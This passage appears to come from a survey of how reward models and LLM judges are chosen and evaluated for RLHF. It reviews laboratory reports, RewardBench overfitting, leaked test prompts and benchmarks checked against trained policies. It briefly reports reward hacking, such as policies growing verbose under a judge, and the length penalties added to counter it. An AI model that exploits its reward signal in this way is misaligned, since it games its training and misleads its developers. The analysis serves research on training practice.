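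A sensible pilot for a team with a few finalists left compares the mean of their rescaled scores with the best single finalist at equal KL. The mean will often have a narrower spread than the individual scores because their disagreements partly cancel. The same $\beta$ would then constrain the policy more, which the team can correct by rescaling the mean. If the ensemble beats the best finalist by less than the noise between runs, the single reward model is the better choice because it takes less compute and is easier to debug. Members from different model families are likely to make more varied errors, but in PPO they can also bring the lineage problems seen with RewardBench 2, so each should pass its own short run before joining the ensemble.

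## Reading what laboratories report about their choice

Laboratories usually describe the reward model they chose in the technical report they publish with a large language model. They write these reports mainly to present a finished product, and may give the reward model only a paragraph. Before copying a choice that worked for a strong model, a reader can use five questions to judge how much evidence supports it.

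1. Did the laboratory compare several candidates, or does it describe only the one it used?
2. What did it measure? Benchmark accuracy is much weaker evidence than human ratings of a trained policy.
3. Did it train a policy with each candidate and test the results? Every laboratory tests its final policy, but a single policy can't show how well another reward model would have worked.
4. Did it report any failures, such as runaway answer length?
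5. Could an outsider repeat the choice? That takes the losing candidates and the tests, as well as the recipe for the winner.

A comparison missing from a report counts as "not reported" rather than "not done", because laboratories leave out experiments to save space or to keep them from competitors. Sometimes a remark implies that pilot runs took place, but the report doesn't give their results.

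### Qwen2.5 and the limits of benchmarks

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) has a separate section on evaluating the reward model, Qwen2.5-RM-72B. The Qwen team compared it with three outside reward models on RewardBench, PPE, an internal set of Chinese human preferences, and RMB, a benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Athene-RM-70B | Qwen2.5-RM-72B |
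|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.0 | 94.1 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| RMB | 59.8 | 64.6 | 74.0 | 68.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 59.3 | 64.3 | 66.5 | 64.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.6 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Chinese preferences | 50.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.3 |

The team writes that its reward model leads on PPE and on the Chinese set. On PPE, it leads on the correctness tests but not on the human votes, which better predicted policy quality in the Chatbot Arena experiment. Its lead on the Chinese set is 0.16 points, which could easily be noise even if the set contained 10,000 pairs.

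RewardBench and RMB rank these four reward models in nearly opposite orders, with a Spearman correlation of −0.8. The Qwen team suspects Goodhart's law, meaning that optimising a reward model for one benchmark may worsen its results on others and perhaps in training as well. The scores fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the benchmarks test different skills, and four reward models are too few to show which is right.

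The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* also states that, through "iterative experimentation", the team found that current benchmarks "do not accurately predict the performance of the RL models trained under their guidance". To find this out, the team must have trained policies against several reward models, or several versions of one, and compared the results with the benchmark scores. The report shows none of these runs, so a reader can't tell whether the benchmarks predicted performance poorly or not at all.

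Published numbers from elsewhere support the claim. Malik and colleagues list scores on several benchmarks for the nine reward models that worked well with their Tülu policy. From their figures, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's average score after PPO is 0.12 for PPE's human votes, −0.10 for RewardBench, −0.32 for RM-Bench and −0.44 for PPE's correctness tests. None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, though the nine policies scored so similarly that there was little difference for any benchmark to predict.

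Other developers are more confident. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, calls PPE a reliable benchmark because its scores correlate strongly with training results. It also says that RewardBench 2 correlates more strongly than earlier benchmarks with results from both PPO and best-of-N. Both claims repeat findings by the benchmarks' own developers, and the findings about trained policies rest on very few reward models. Readers should look up the original experiment before relying on such a claim in a laboratory's report.

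The Qwen team's account of how it built the reward model is more useful than the scores. The preference pairs contain answers from Qwen checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the prompts are the ones the team later used for reinforcement learning. The reward model's training data therefore matches the policy's prompts and answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team prioritized prompts whose answers varied most in reward score. This is a practical use of reward variance, but the team reports no run without this prioritization.

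The team also reports where it did not rely on the reward model. It considered mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning hard for a reward model to judge, so it trained those skills with DPO on about 150,000 pairs. It used checks such as running code and matching answers to decide which responses were good. It limited reinforcement learning to short prompts, partly because few reward models give suitable scores on long ones.

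### Judges in place of scalar reward models

By 2026, at least one large developer had stopped using scalar reward models in post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes using rules or test cases to supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model (an LLM judge used for training) together with data built around rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet.

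Unusually, DeepSeek trains the same network as both policy and judge, applying reinforcement learning to both writing and grading answers. This removes any mismatch in lineage between the two. It could also create a new weakness, because a model that has learned a false statement may write it and then grade it as correct. And since the judge changes during training, a benchmark score for one checkpoint would be a poor guide to the rewards a few hundred steps later.

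DeepSeek claims "highly robust scoring" and better performance with only a small set of human annotations. The passage on the judge doesn't include any scores, a named rival or a run with a different reward model. A reader may infer from "better performance" that DeepSeek made a comparison, but can't assess it. The final model's test results don't help much either. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different domains and then taught a single model to imitate more than ten of them, so the released model is two steps removed from the judge.

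NVIDIA gives a much fuller account in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Its developers turned Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open model, into a judge that reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). They trained the judge by reinforcement learning with the reward

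$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1}-G_{h1}| - |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| - |P_r-G_r|$$

where $P$ is the judge's prediction, $G$ the correct value from the data, $h1$ and $h2$ the two helpfulness scores, $r$ the ranking, and $I_{\text{format}}$ equals 1 if the output breaks the required format. Suppose the data give the answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge predicts 3, 2 and 3. It is off by one on the first score and by one on the ranking, so its reward is −2. A perfect verdict earns 0.

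This training rewards the judge for agreeing with labels. The developers tracked its accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench (a test for LLM judges) and an internal validation set, and it improved steadily on all three. To justify using a judge, they cite other researchers' findings that judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are harder to exploit. They do not report comparing the two kinds themselves, or training a policy with a different judge.

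They do report a problem from their training runs. With the judge's scores as the only reward, responses quickly grew longer. The developers don't count this as reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge never saw. To stop it, they added a bonus for being shorter than the other answers to the same prompt:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

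Each $\tilde w$ is a length rescaled from 0 for the longest in the group to 1 for the shortest, minus the group's mean on that scale. If four answers have reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments for reasoning are about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. These are small next to a five-point score, so a clearly better answer still scores higher. The shortest answer received a further 0.5 only if its quality score was in roughly the top fifth of its group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training, and the developers report no loss of accuracy.

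*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this judge, its training data and the length controls, but compares answers differently. Nemotron 3 Nano arranges the 16 answers to each prompt in a ring and compares each answer only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compares every answer with every other, which would take 120 comparisons for 16 answers. Reusing a judge that has already trained one good policy is sensible, but its record with Nemotron 3 Nano is only indirect evidence of how well it will train a different policy.

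LLM judges have taken over only part of the grading. In Nemotron 3 Nano's training with verifiable rewards, the listed environments contain about 350,000 tasks before filtering, and an LLM judge grades only about 15,000 of them. The rest have answers that a program can check, such as code with unit tests or changes to a simulated company's database. The human-preference stage came between two rounds of training with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 divides the grading in a similar way. The move to judges is not universal, since Rufus-Air still uses a scalar reward model.

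### Reports that compare algorithms

A laboratory may explain how it chose its training algorithm but not its reward model. In *Command A* (2025), the report on its model for businesses, Cohere describes trying four methods of preference training for instruction following, including DPO, and choosing its own method, SRPO, because it did best across the evaluation tasks. For the reward model, the report gives two benchmark scores, 92.7% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RMB. Each would have come second in the Qwen team's table, behind a different model. These scores show that the reward model was competitive on the benchmarks, but not that it was the best one for training Command A.

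Cohere does explain a failure in training the reward model. On a second pass through the same data, the reward model memorised examples and its performance collapsed. Cohere therefore trained it in two stages on different data, starting with about 4 million lower-quality pairs that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled, and then 350,000 high-quality ones. It also replaced the usual hard labels with probabilities. If $p$ is the target probability that the first answer is better, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is

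$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Cohere set $p$ to 0.5 for its most reliable ties, so the reward model learned to score those answers equally. For its most reliable preferences it used 0.999, which corresponds to a gap of about 6.9 between the two scores. A hard label of 1 sets no such limit, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A team that trains its own reward model can use these values without seeing Cohere's data.

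Cohere brought in human ratings during a final polishing phase, when it trained the policy on best-of-N answers, then alternated between preference training on fixed data and online reinforcement learning until human preference for the model stopped improving. The ratings are good evidence for the recipe as a whole, since people judged the policy itself. Cohere also refined its instruction-following data with internal reward models trained on its most recent Command A checkpoints, so it must have had several versions. In its account of the reward model, Cohere doesn't report dropping any version after seeing weak results, though a reader may infer that it did.

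Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains a similar comparison of algorithms. Meta used a reward model to select answers for SFT, then trained the policy with DPO, mostly on recent preference data collected with the best models from earlier rounds. It also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on IFEval. As with Tülu 3, a different reward model might have changed the result.

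*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained better reward models as new batches of human preferences arrived, then used them to train the next version of the policy. Early versions used only rejection sampling, and Meta added PPO later. To show the potential gain from rejection sampling, the paper plots the gap between the highest and median reward among up to 100 answers to a prompt. The gap grows with more samples, but it is calculated from the reward model's own scores, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the highest-scoring answers.

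### What the reports disclose

The table below applies the first four questions to five models, using the passages in which each laboratory describes its reward model or judge. "Not reported" means that those passages don't give the information. The table includes Nemotron-Cascade for contrast because its developers trained policies against reward models of several sizes.

| Model | Candidates compared | Measure | Policies trained to compare them | Failures or limits reported |
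|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None for the judge |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Not reported | Two public benchmarks, one internal test | Not reported | Reasoning grew too long |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Reward models of several sizes | RewardBench, ArenaHard, answer length | Yes | Longer answers with a 7B reward model; lower IFEval scores |
| Command A | Not reported | RewardBench and RMB; human ratings of the final policy | Not reported | Collapse on a second pass through the data |
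| Qwen2.5 | Three outside reward models | Three public benchmarks, one internal test | Inferred, no runs shown | Benchmarks did not predict trained policies |

Of the five, only Nemotron-Cascade documents a comparison of trained policies, and its developers varied mainly the size of the reward model. None of the five documents training a policy with each of several published reward models and comparing the results. Laboratories of this size usually build their own reward models, so they may never have had to choose among published ones, as a smaller team does when it downloads one. Any pilots they ran probably compared datasets and versions of a single in-house model.

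The reports do better at giving outsiders what they would need to build the same reward model. The Nemotron 3 Nano report names the starting model, the main datasets, the batch size and every constant in the judge's reward. Cohere gives the number of pairs, learning rates and batch sizes, but part of its data comes from its own annotators. The Qwen team names its public benchmarks and the three outside reward models, so anyone can rerun that part of its comparison, but its Chinese test is internal and some of its training prompts are proprietary. DeepSeek's description of its judge is too short to follow.

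An outsider who rebuilds NVIDIA's judge exactly still can't repeat the choice, because they don't know which other judges NVIDIA considered or by what margin it chose this one, if it compared any at all. The recipe shows that this judge can train a good policy under NVIDIA's conditions. For a team with a different policy, it is one more candidate for the shortlist.

### Testing the judge by training with it

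Judges still show a gap between accuracy and usefulness. Lai and colleagues found that a policy collapsed under a judge with good benchmark scores, so a laboratory can't validate a judge by its accuracy alone. Yet developers usually train judges to agree with labels.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge carefully but does not test it on policies. It has several frontier models grade the same answers against a rubric, then trains a smaller judge to reproduce the median grade for each criterion. If three models award 1, 1 and 0.2 for a criterion, the target is 1, so the one low grade has no effect. A mistake that most of the models share still affects the target, as it would affect the score from an ensemble of reward models.

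Training rewards the judge for a valid output format and for matching the grades or the extracted facts. Its written reasoning is not supervised, because a program can't check it. The judge could therefore reach right verdicts for the wrong reasons, as Lai and colleagues found with RRM-32B.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) goes further and trains policies. It compares 4-billion-parameter judges, some trained for judging and some used off the shelf, by the quality of the 4-billion-parameter policies they produced. Judges reason before giving a verdict in "Thinking" mode and give only the verdict in "Answer-Only" mode. Policy quality is measured on an Elo scale, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

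With Answer-Only judges, training the judge clearly helped. The best policy reached 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one, and the trained judge stayed ahead at every matching point. With Thinking judges, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy stood at 542. A laboratory would therefore recommend the trained judge if it reported only the peak, but the off-the-shelf judge if it reported only step 460.

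Thinking gave the higher peak among off-the-shelf judges, but Answer-Only did among trained judges. A team that intended to train its judge later would therefore have chosen the wrong mode if it had relied on a pilot with untrained judges.

In a separate test, the researchers trained policies with checkpoints saved at different points in the training of a 4B Thinking judge. They conclude that the most accurate judge on a fixed test does not necessarily train the best policy. This test is weaker evidence than the direct comparison because the published plot shows fitted curves instead of the measured results.

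A fair comparison of judges changes only the judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that keeps the policy, data, training settings, rubric weights and final evaluator the same. One judge, Qwen3-8B, writes a yes or no for each criterion. Another, a frozen model with a small linear classifier attached, estimates the probability that an answer meets the criterion.

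This design answers the third question directly, but it needs a large test set. The policy trained with the Qwen3-8B judge scored 0.594, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.662. If another policy's score were independent and equally uncertain, the two scores would have to differ by about 0.10 before the gap was clearly more than noise. Comparing the two policies' answers question by question would narrow that margin. A laboratory that tests judges this way should publish the intervals along with the scores, so that readers can tell whether a difference might be due to chance.

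## Whether leaderboards sent reward-model work the wrong way

Critics of reward-model leaderboards say that developers tuned their reward models to a public ranking without improving the policies trained with them. They usually mean RewardBench, and there is good evidence that developers tuned for it. It is harder to show that the effort was wasted, because even a real improvement in a reward model may not improve the policy trained with it.

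### The climb to 95%

When Ai2 launched RewardBench in March 2024, the top reward models mostly scored between 60 and 70%, and only one scored above 80%. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's authors, gives these figures in an Interconnects retrospective from a few months later, when the best models had already passed 90%. He had confirmation that people at Apple, Google, Databricks, Perplexity, Nvidia and Cohere had used the benchmark. He attributes its quick success to a narrow purpose, simple code and no competition, and he already thought it needed a second version.

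Developers soon began to make design decisions by RewardBench score. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models that ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024. The team used the benchmark to compare preference datasets and eight loss functions. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, and a slightly altered version came second at 93.7. After releasing the models, the team filtered the data again and raised the larger model's score to 96.8. It held that version back for more testing because it couldn't tell whether such high scores came from overfitting or from a better reward signal.

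Many other developers then built on the same work. By mid-2025 the leaderboard listed 166 reward models. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or trained on very similar data. Its developers, who also made the first Skywork models, call this "stagnant progress" since September 2024.

New papers still report small gains on RewardBench. In February 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reported a score of 93.6, compared with 93.1 for the best Skywork model of the same size. Given the size of each section of the benchmark, that is a net difference of roughly ten answers out of 2,985. The paper also tests its reward model in best-of-N, so RewardBench is not its only evidence.

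### Whether the gains showed up on other benchmarks

A reward model that has become a better judge of answers should also do better on tests its developers weren't tracking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks often fell or stayed the same.

The paper lists scores for 24 Bradley-Terry reward models, some from its developers' first generation and others from other teams. Ten score in the 80s on RewardBench and fourteen score 90 or more. The table gives the average of each group.

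| Benchmark | Ten reward models in the 80s | Fourteen at 90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 71.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| RMB | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| RM-Bench | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBench | 61.7 | 63.7 |

The higher group leads by more than eight points on RewardBench, but by an average of only 1.3 points on the last five benchmarks, and it has no lead on human votes. In one extreme case, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4 on RewardBench but agrees with only 52.3% of the human votes, barely above chance, while RM-Mistral-7B scores 80.9 and agrees with 61.8%.

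Two variants with modified losses, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored slightly higher than Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model on RewardBench (94.4 and 95.0 against 94.3) but lower on average across all seven benchmarks (65.0 and 71.0 against 71.2). The Skywork developers say that this finding covers only one series of models. They also have an interest in it, since they argue that better data matter more than new losses and were releasing reward models trained on their own new data.

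They also used the first Skywork models to look for wrong labels in a large pool of preference pairs, then asked people to judge a sample of the labels that the models would have reversed. People agreed with the 8B model's reversals 57% of the time and with the 27B model's 61% of the time. Both models had scored above 92 on RewardBench.

RewardBench 2 is the exception in the table, with the higher group leading by 16 points. Developers more likely became good at certain kinds of question than simply memorised the old ones, because most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 were new. Its Safety and Focus domains were developed from the Safety and Chat Hard sections of the original. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tülu 3 8B SFT on different data, and the one trained on Skywork's preference pairs scored 93.7 on Focus but only 62.9 on Factuality. The one trained on Tülu's pairs scored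 71.3 on Focus and 74.3 on Factuality. Factuality best predicted best-of-16 results, so the skill the model learned best from Skywork's data was not the most useful one.

### The evidence for "metric capture"

Malik and colleagues also report that scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark are less correlated for outside models than for their own. They write that this suggests possible "metric capture" of the old version, meaning that developers had come to optimise the score instead of the quality it was supposed to measure.

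The paper makes this claim in a single sentence beside a plot and gives no correlation for the outside models. For 17 of its own reward models, the correlation is 0.97. That falls to 0.90 without the three flipped-label models, which did badly on everything and so raise the correlation between any two benchmarks. The correlation for the 24 reward models in the Skywork list is 0.87, though these may not be the same outside models that Malik and colleagues plotted. With so few models, the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 is far too small to show capture.

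The leading models' fall of 20 points or more is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems, because RewardBench 2 has a harder format. A reward model that gets 93% of pairs right would pass only about 80% of RewardBench 2's four-answer prompts if its errors were independent. On that assumption, the format alone would account for more than half of the higher group's drop from 93 to 72 in the table. Harder questions could account for the rest. The small gains on the other five benchmarks are better evidence that developers had overfitted to RewardBench.

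### Leaked test prompts

In the original RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues warned that some reward models might have been trained on data from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two of the tests that had supplied RewardBench's prompts. Later in 2024, the benchmark's maintainers told the Skywork team that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, one of the datasets Skywork had used, also seemed to overlap with RewardBench.

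Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had written those prompts. The maintainers suspect that it had been trained on the test prompts and reproduced them, though nobody has confirmed this. Liu and colleagues then ran the maintainers' script, which looks for shared runs of about seven or more words, on their own data and on two other popular preference datasets.

| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
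|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The leak affected several top-ranked models, whose developers had trained on these datasets. It doesn't seem to have raised scores, though. When Liu and colleagues retrained their two reward models on the cleaned data, the average scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing all the remaining matches changed almost nothing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preferences in many of the deleted pairs conflicted with RewardBench's.

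The leak might also have had little effect simply because a reward model judges answers, and having seen a prompt with two other answers gives it only limited help in judging the ones in the test. But a half-point change after retraining could be chance, and the team did not repeat the experiment with Preference 700K, which had more matches. The leaks are well documented, but there is no evidence so far that they explain the high scores.

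Developers have since become more careful. The Skywork developers, for their second generation of models, removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, then searched for shorter runs and found no further real leaks. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes that contamination is a concern for many reward-model benchmarks because their data come from language models. Its own benchmark takes some test items from the validation splits of existing datasets, which developers normally leave out of training.

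Leaks can also distort test results for trained policies. Lambert lists several overlaps between training sets and these tests, including one between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When a reward model's benchmark gain appears to carry over to the policy, a leak may therefore account for part of the policy's apparent improvement.

### Whether the gains reached trained policies

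The most direct way to test whether leaderboards misdirected reward-model work is to train policies with the reward models. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with policy quality, and the Qwen team has complained that benchmarks didn't predict its training results. Neither case shows how policy quality changes when a developer raises a reward model's RewardBench score.

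The PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues comes closer. Eleven of their reward models had a Tülu base model and unflipped labels, and they differed most clearly in their preference data. The table gives average scores calculated from the paper's results.

| Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu only | 6 | 77.9 | 51.6 | 60.1 |
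| Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 83.7 | 52.6 | 60.0 |
| Skywork only | 2 | 87.7 | 49.6 | 57.8 |

Using Skywork's data instead of Tülu's raised the RewardBench score by ten points but lowered the best-of-16 and PPO results by about two points each. Training on both datasets raised RewardBench by six points and best-of-16 by one compared with Tülu's data alone, and left PPO unchanged. A team that chose its data by RewardBench score would therefore have picked Skywork's data alone, which did worst of the three options in best-of-16 and PPO. The groups are small, and their training settings also varied. The test also favoured Tülu's data, which matched the policy and the PPO prompts. The comparison shows that a higher RewardBench score can come with a worse policy, but not that Skywork's data are worse in general.

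*Skywork-Reward-V2* has a more favourable result. Its developers trained two policies by reinforcement learning against two reward models from their first generation and two from their second. The policy scores below are averages over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (after SFT)* | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
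| First generation, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First generation, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Second generation, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Second generation, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The second-generation 4B model scored lower on RewardBench than the older 27B model, yet both policies did better when trained against it. Average scores over seven benchmarks rank the four reward models in the same order as the results of both sets of policies, which suggests that progress on a broad set of benchmarks can carry over to training. A high RewardBench score does not guarantee a better policy, since the first-generation 8B model scored 93.1 and training against it left the Llama policy worse than before.

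The developers were testing their own product, and they took the training prompts from the pool of preference data used for the new reward models. Matching prompts seemed to help in the Tülu experiments, so this overlap may explain part of the new models' lead. Chat benchmarks also tend to favour reward models trained on chat preferences.

A reward model that ranks near the top of RewardBench can also improve a policy at some kinds of chat and make it worse elsewhere. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a policy with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then one of RewardBench's leaders. The policy improved strongly on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and InFoBench but got worse on two tests of instruction following, IFEval and FollowBench. The paper promotes a different method, which scores answers against a checklist written for each prompt.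 Specialised reward models scored much higher than the checklists on RewardBench but were generally less useful for training, although the Skywork model beat the checklists by a large margin on AlpacaEval.

### The case for leaderboards

RewardBench was better than what it replaced, which was leftover preference pairs whose labels were often disputed. As a common test with clearer answers, it let teams notice a bad reward model without training a policy. The three reward models with flipped labels scored 67.9, 54.2 and 21.9 on RewardBench, while the other fourteen in that experiment all scored above 76. The leaderboard would have worked well for a team that used it only to avoid such failures.

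The competition also produced data and models that anyone can use. Liu and colleagues published the 80,000 preference pairs behind their winning models. Malik and colleagues found that adding those pairs to Tülu's raised the RewardBench 2 average for every base model they tried. The Skywork team also used the pairs as the starting point for its second generation of models. Much of the evidence against RewardBench exists only because dozens of developers released models that critics could download and test. Developers might have released these models without a leaderboard, but a public ranking gives a small team a strong reason to publish.

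RewardBench 2 also predicted best-of-N results well, which is a further point in the benchmarks' favour. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues scored on both benchmarks, the original RewardBench has a 0.95 correlation with best-of-16 results. Without the three flipped-label models, that correlation drops to 0.43, compared with 0.65 for RewardBench 2. The newer benchmark is therefore a better guide for a team choosing among decent candidates, though this comparison uses only fourteen reward models from one laboratory.

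The benchmark's authors never claimed that a high score would guarantee a good policy, and in the first paper they called the link to training an unresolved question. In his retrospective, Lambert acknowledged bugs in the dataset and doubts about that link, but he also saw a clear trend of better models climbing the ranking. Malik and colleagues describe a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for successful training with a reward model. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, titled *RewardEval*, they concede that better evaluation has not made reward models correspondingly more useful.

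These warnings are a fair but incomplete defence of the authors. In its launch post, Ai2 encouraged researchers to use RewardBench when making training decisions. A leaderboard also sorts its entries by one number, and a developer who wants attention will try to raise that number regardless of the paper's limitations section.

### Overfitting, mismatch and saturation

How much effort was wasted depends on why higher leaderboard scores did not produce better policies. Three explanations each fit at least some of the evidence, and more than one can apply to the same reward model.

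If developers overfitted to RewardBench, they improved their scores on its kinds of question without making their reward models much better at judging other answers. The gain should then shrink on other benchmarks, before any policy is involved, and the scores of the 24 reward models show this. If overfitting is the main cause, the work that took scores from the mid-80s to the mid-90s was mostly wasted, even for teams that only wanted a reward model for best-of-N. The comparison doesn't cover the earlier climb from the 60s, which may well have brought real improvements.

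A mismatch with the policy would mean that the reward model did improve, but not for the policy or prompts that a given team uses. The same reward model should then help one policy and fail with another. The first-generation Skywork 8B model fits this, since it raised the Qwen policy's average by six points and lowered the Llama policy's by almost two. Shared lineage can't explain that case, because the reward model was built on a Llama model. When mismatch is the problem, little of the work is lost, because another team can still reuse the data and the recipe. The finished model does lose value, and unfortunately leaderboards rank finished models.

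Saturation means that the reward model improved but the policy had nothing more to gain from a better one. The policies trained with the nine successful Tülu reward models ended up almost equally good, which supports this explanation. If so, the extra accuracy was of no use for PPO. It could still help in best-of-N or in filtering training data, so whether the effort was wasted would depend on what the reward model was for.

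However, saturation can't be a general rule. In the Skywork experiment, the Llama policy's average varied by nine points depending on the reward model, although all four reward models scored above 93 on RewardBench. The results may differ because Malik and colleagues averaged nine tests that mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, while the Skywork team used four chat benchmarks, where the choice of reward model probably matters more.

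Overfitting has stronger evidence than mismatch or saturation because it shows up across many developers' models and doesn't depend on the details of a training run. The evidence for the other two comes from a few policies, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### The effort nobody has measured

No study has added up the resources developers put into climbing the leaderboard. The final training runs probably took little compute. If each of the 166 entries had taken as much as Tülu 3's 8B reward model, the total would be about 12,000 GPU-hours, roughly what the Tülu 3 team used for a single reinforcement learning run at 405 billion parameters. This estimate leaves out failed attempts and the extra compute for larger models, but it also counts some entries that needed no reward-model training.

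The larger loss was probably people's time, which is much harder to estimate. The Skywork team reports that fewer than 20 annotators worked over roughly nine months on the data for its second generation of reward models. That work aimed to improve preference data in general, and the resulting models did well on far more than RewardBench, so it would be unfair to count it as time lost to the leaderboard.

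We also don't know what developers would have done without leaderboards. They might have trained more policies and learned sooner which reward models worked, or they might equally have kept using noisy preference sets or private tests that nobody else could check. Large companies may have been affected least. Lambert writes that, from what he hears, they mostly judge reward models by agreement with human preferences in domains similar to their training data. If so, leaderboards mainly influenced academic groups and developers of open models, who have the least compute to spare for full training runs.

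Some teams now aim for a high average score across several benchmarks instead of a high score on one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes a budgeting guide for this. A team sets a target for its average score over six benchmarks and stops collecting data when another million pairs adds less than, for example, 0.3 points. An average of six is harder to overfit than a single benchmark. Teams that follow the guide also check best-of-N curves, but they don't train a policy before deciding to stop.

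## What evaluation work researchers ask for instead

Even an average over several benchmarks measures only the reward model, not the policy trained with it. Researchers who want better evaluations mostly agree that benchmark developers should show that their scores are linked to training results. They disagree about which prompts, answers and measures to use, and most of their proposals rest on training experiments with fewer than twenty reward models.

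### Benchmarks checked against trained policies

Frick and colleagues argue that only the quality of the trained policy matters in the end, so developers should test whether a benchmark's scores for reward models correlate with the quality of the policies trained with them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this correlation among its criteria for a good benchmark.

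*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the person asking wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer above 4 out of 5 on average for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's criteria, the answers that covered the points averaged about 4.9, and those that avoided them averaged about 1.5.

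The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model graded the results against each user's criteria. The table gives averages over the benchmark's three domains, with the policy scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
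| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 21.9 | 32.9 |
| *None (the starting policy)* | | 13.6 | 13.6 |

The benchmark's rank correlation with the policy scores is 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Both versions of an earlier personalised benchmark reached 0.09 for best-of-N and at most 0.14 for PPO. These results don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark lets teams choose reward models "with confidence", because a random ordering of the six reward models would reach 0.26 or more about one time in three, and 0.37 or more one time in four.

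InternLM2-1.8B causes most of the disagreement, since it came last on the benchmark and second in both policy tests. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. The results are therefore consistent with the benchmark being either nearly useless or very good. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals, but these cover each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. More pairs would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only six reward models.

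The PPO results also have problems. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero, and training with two of the six reward models made the policy worse. The policy trained with Skywork-V2 8B scored 36 in one domain and 2 in another, so the ranking may partly reflect which runs collapsed.

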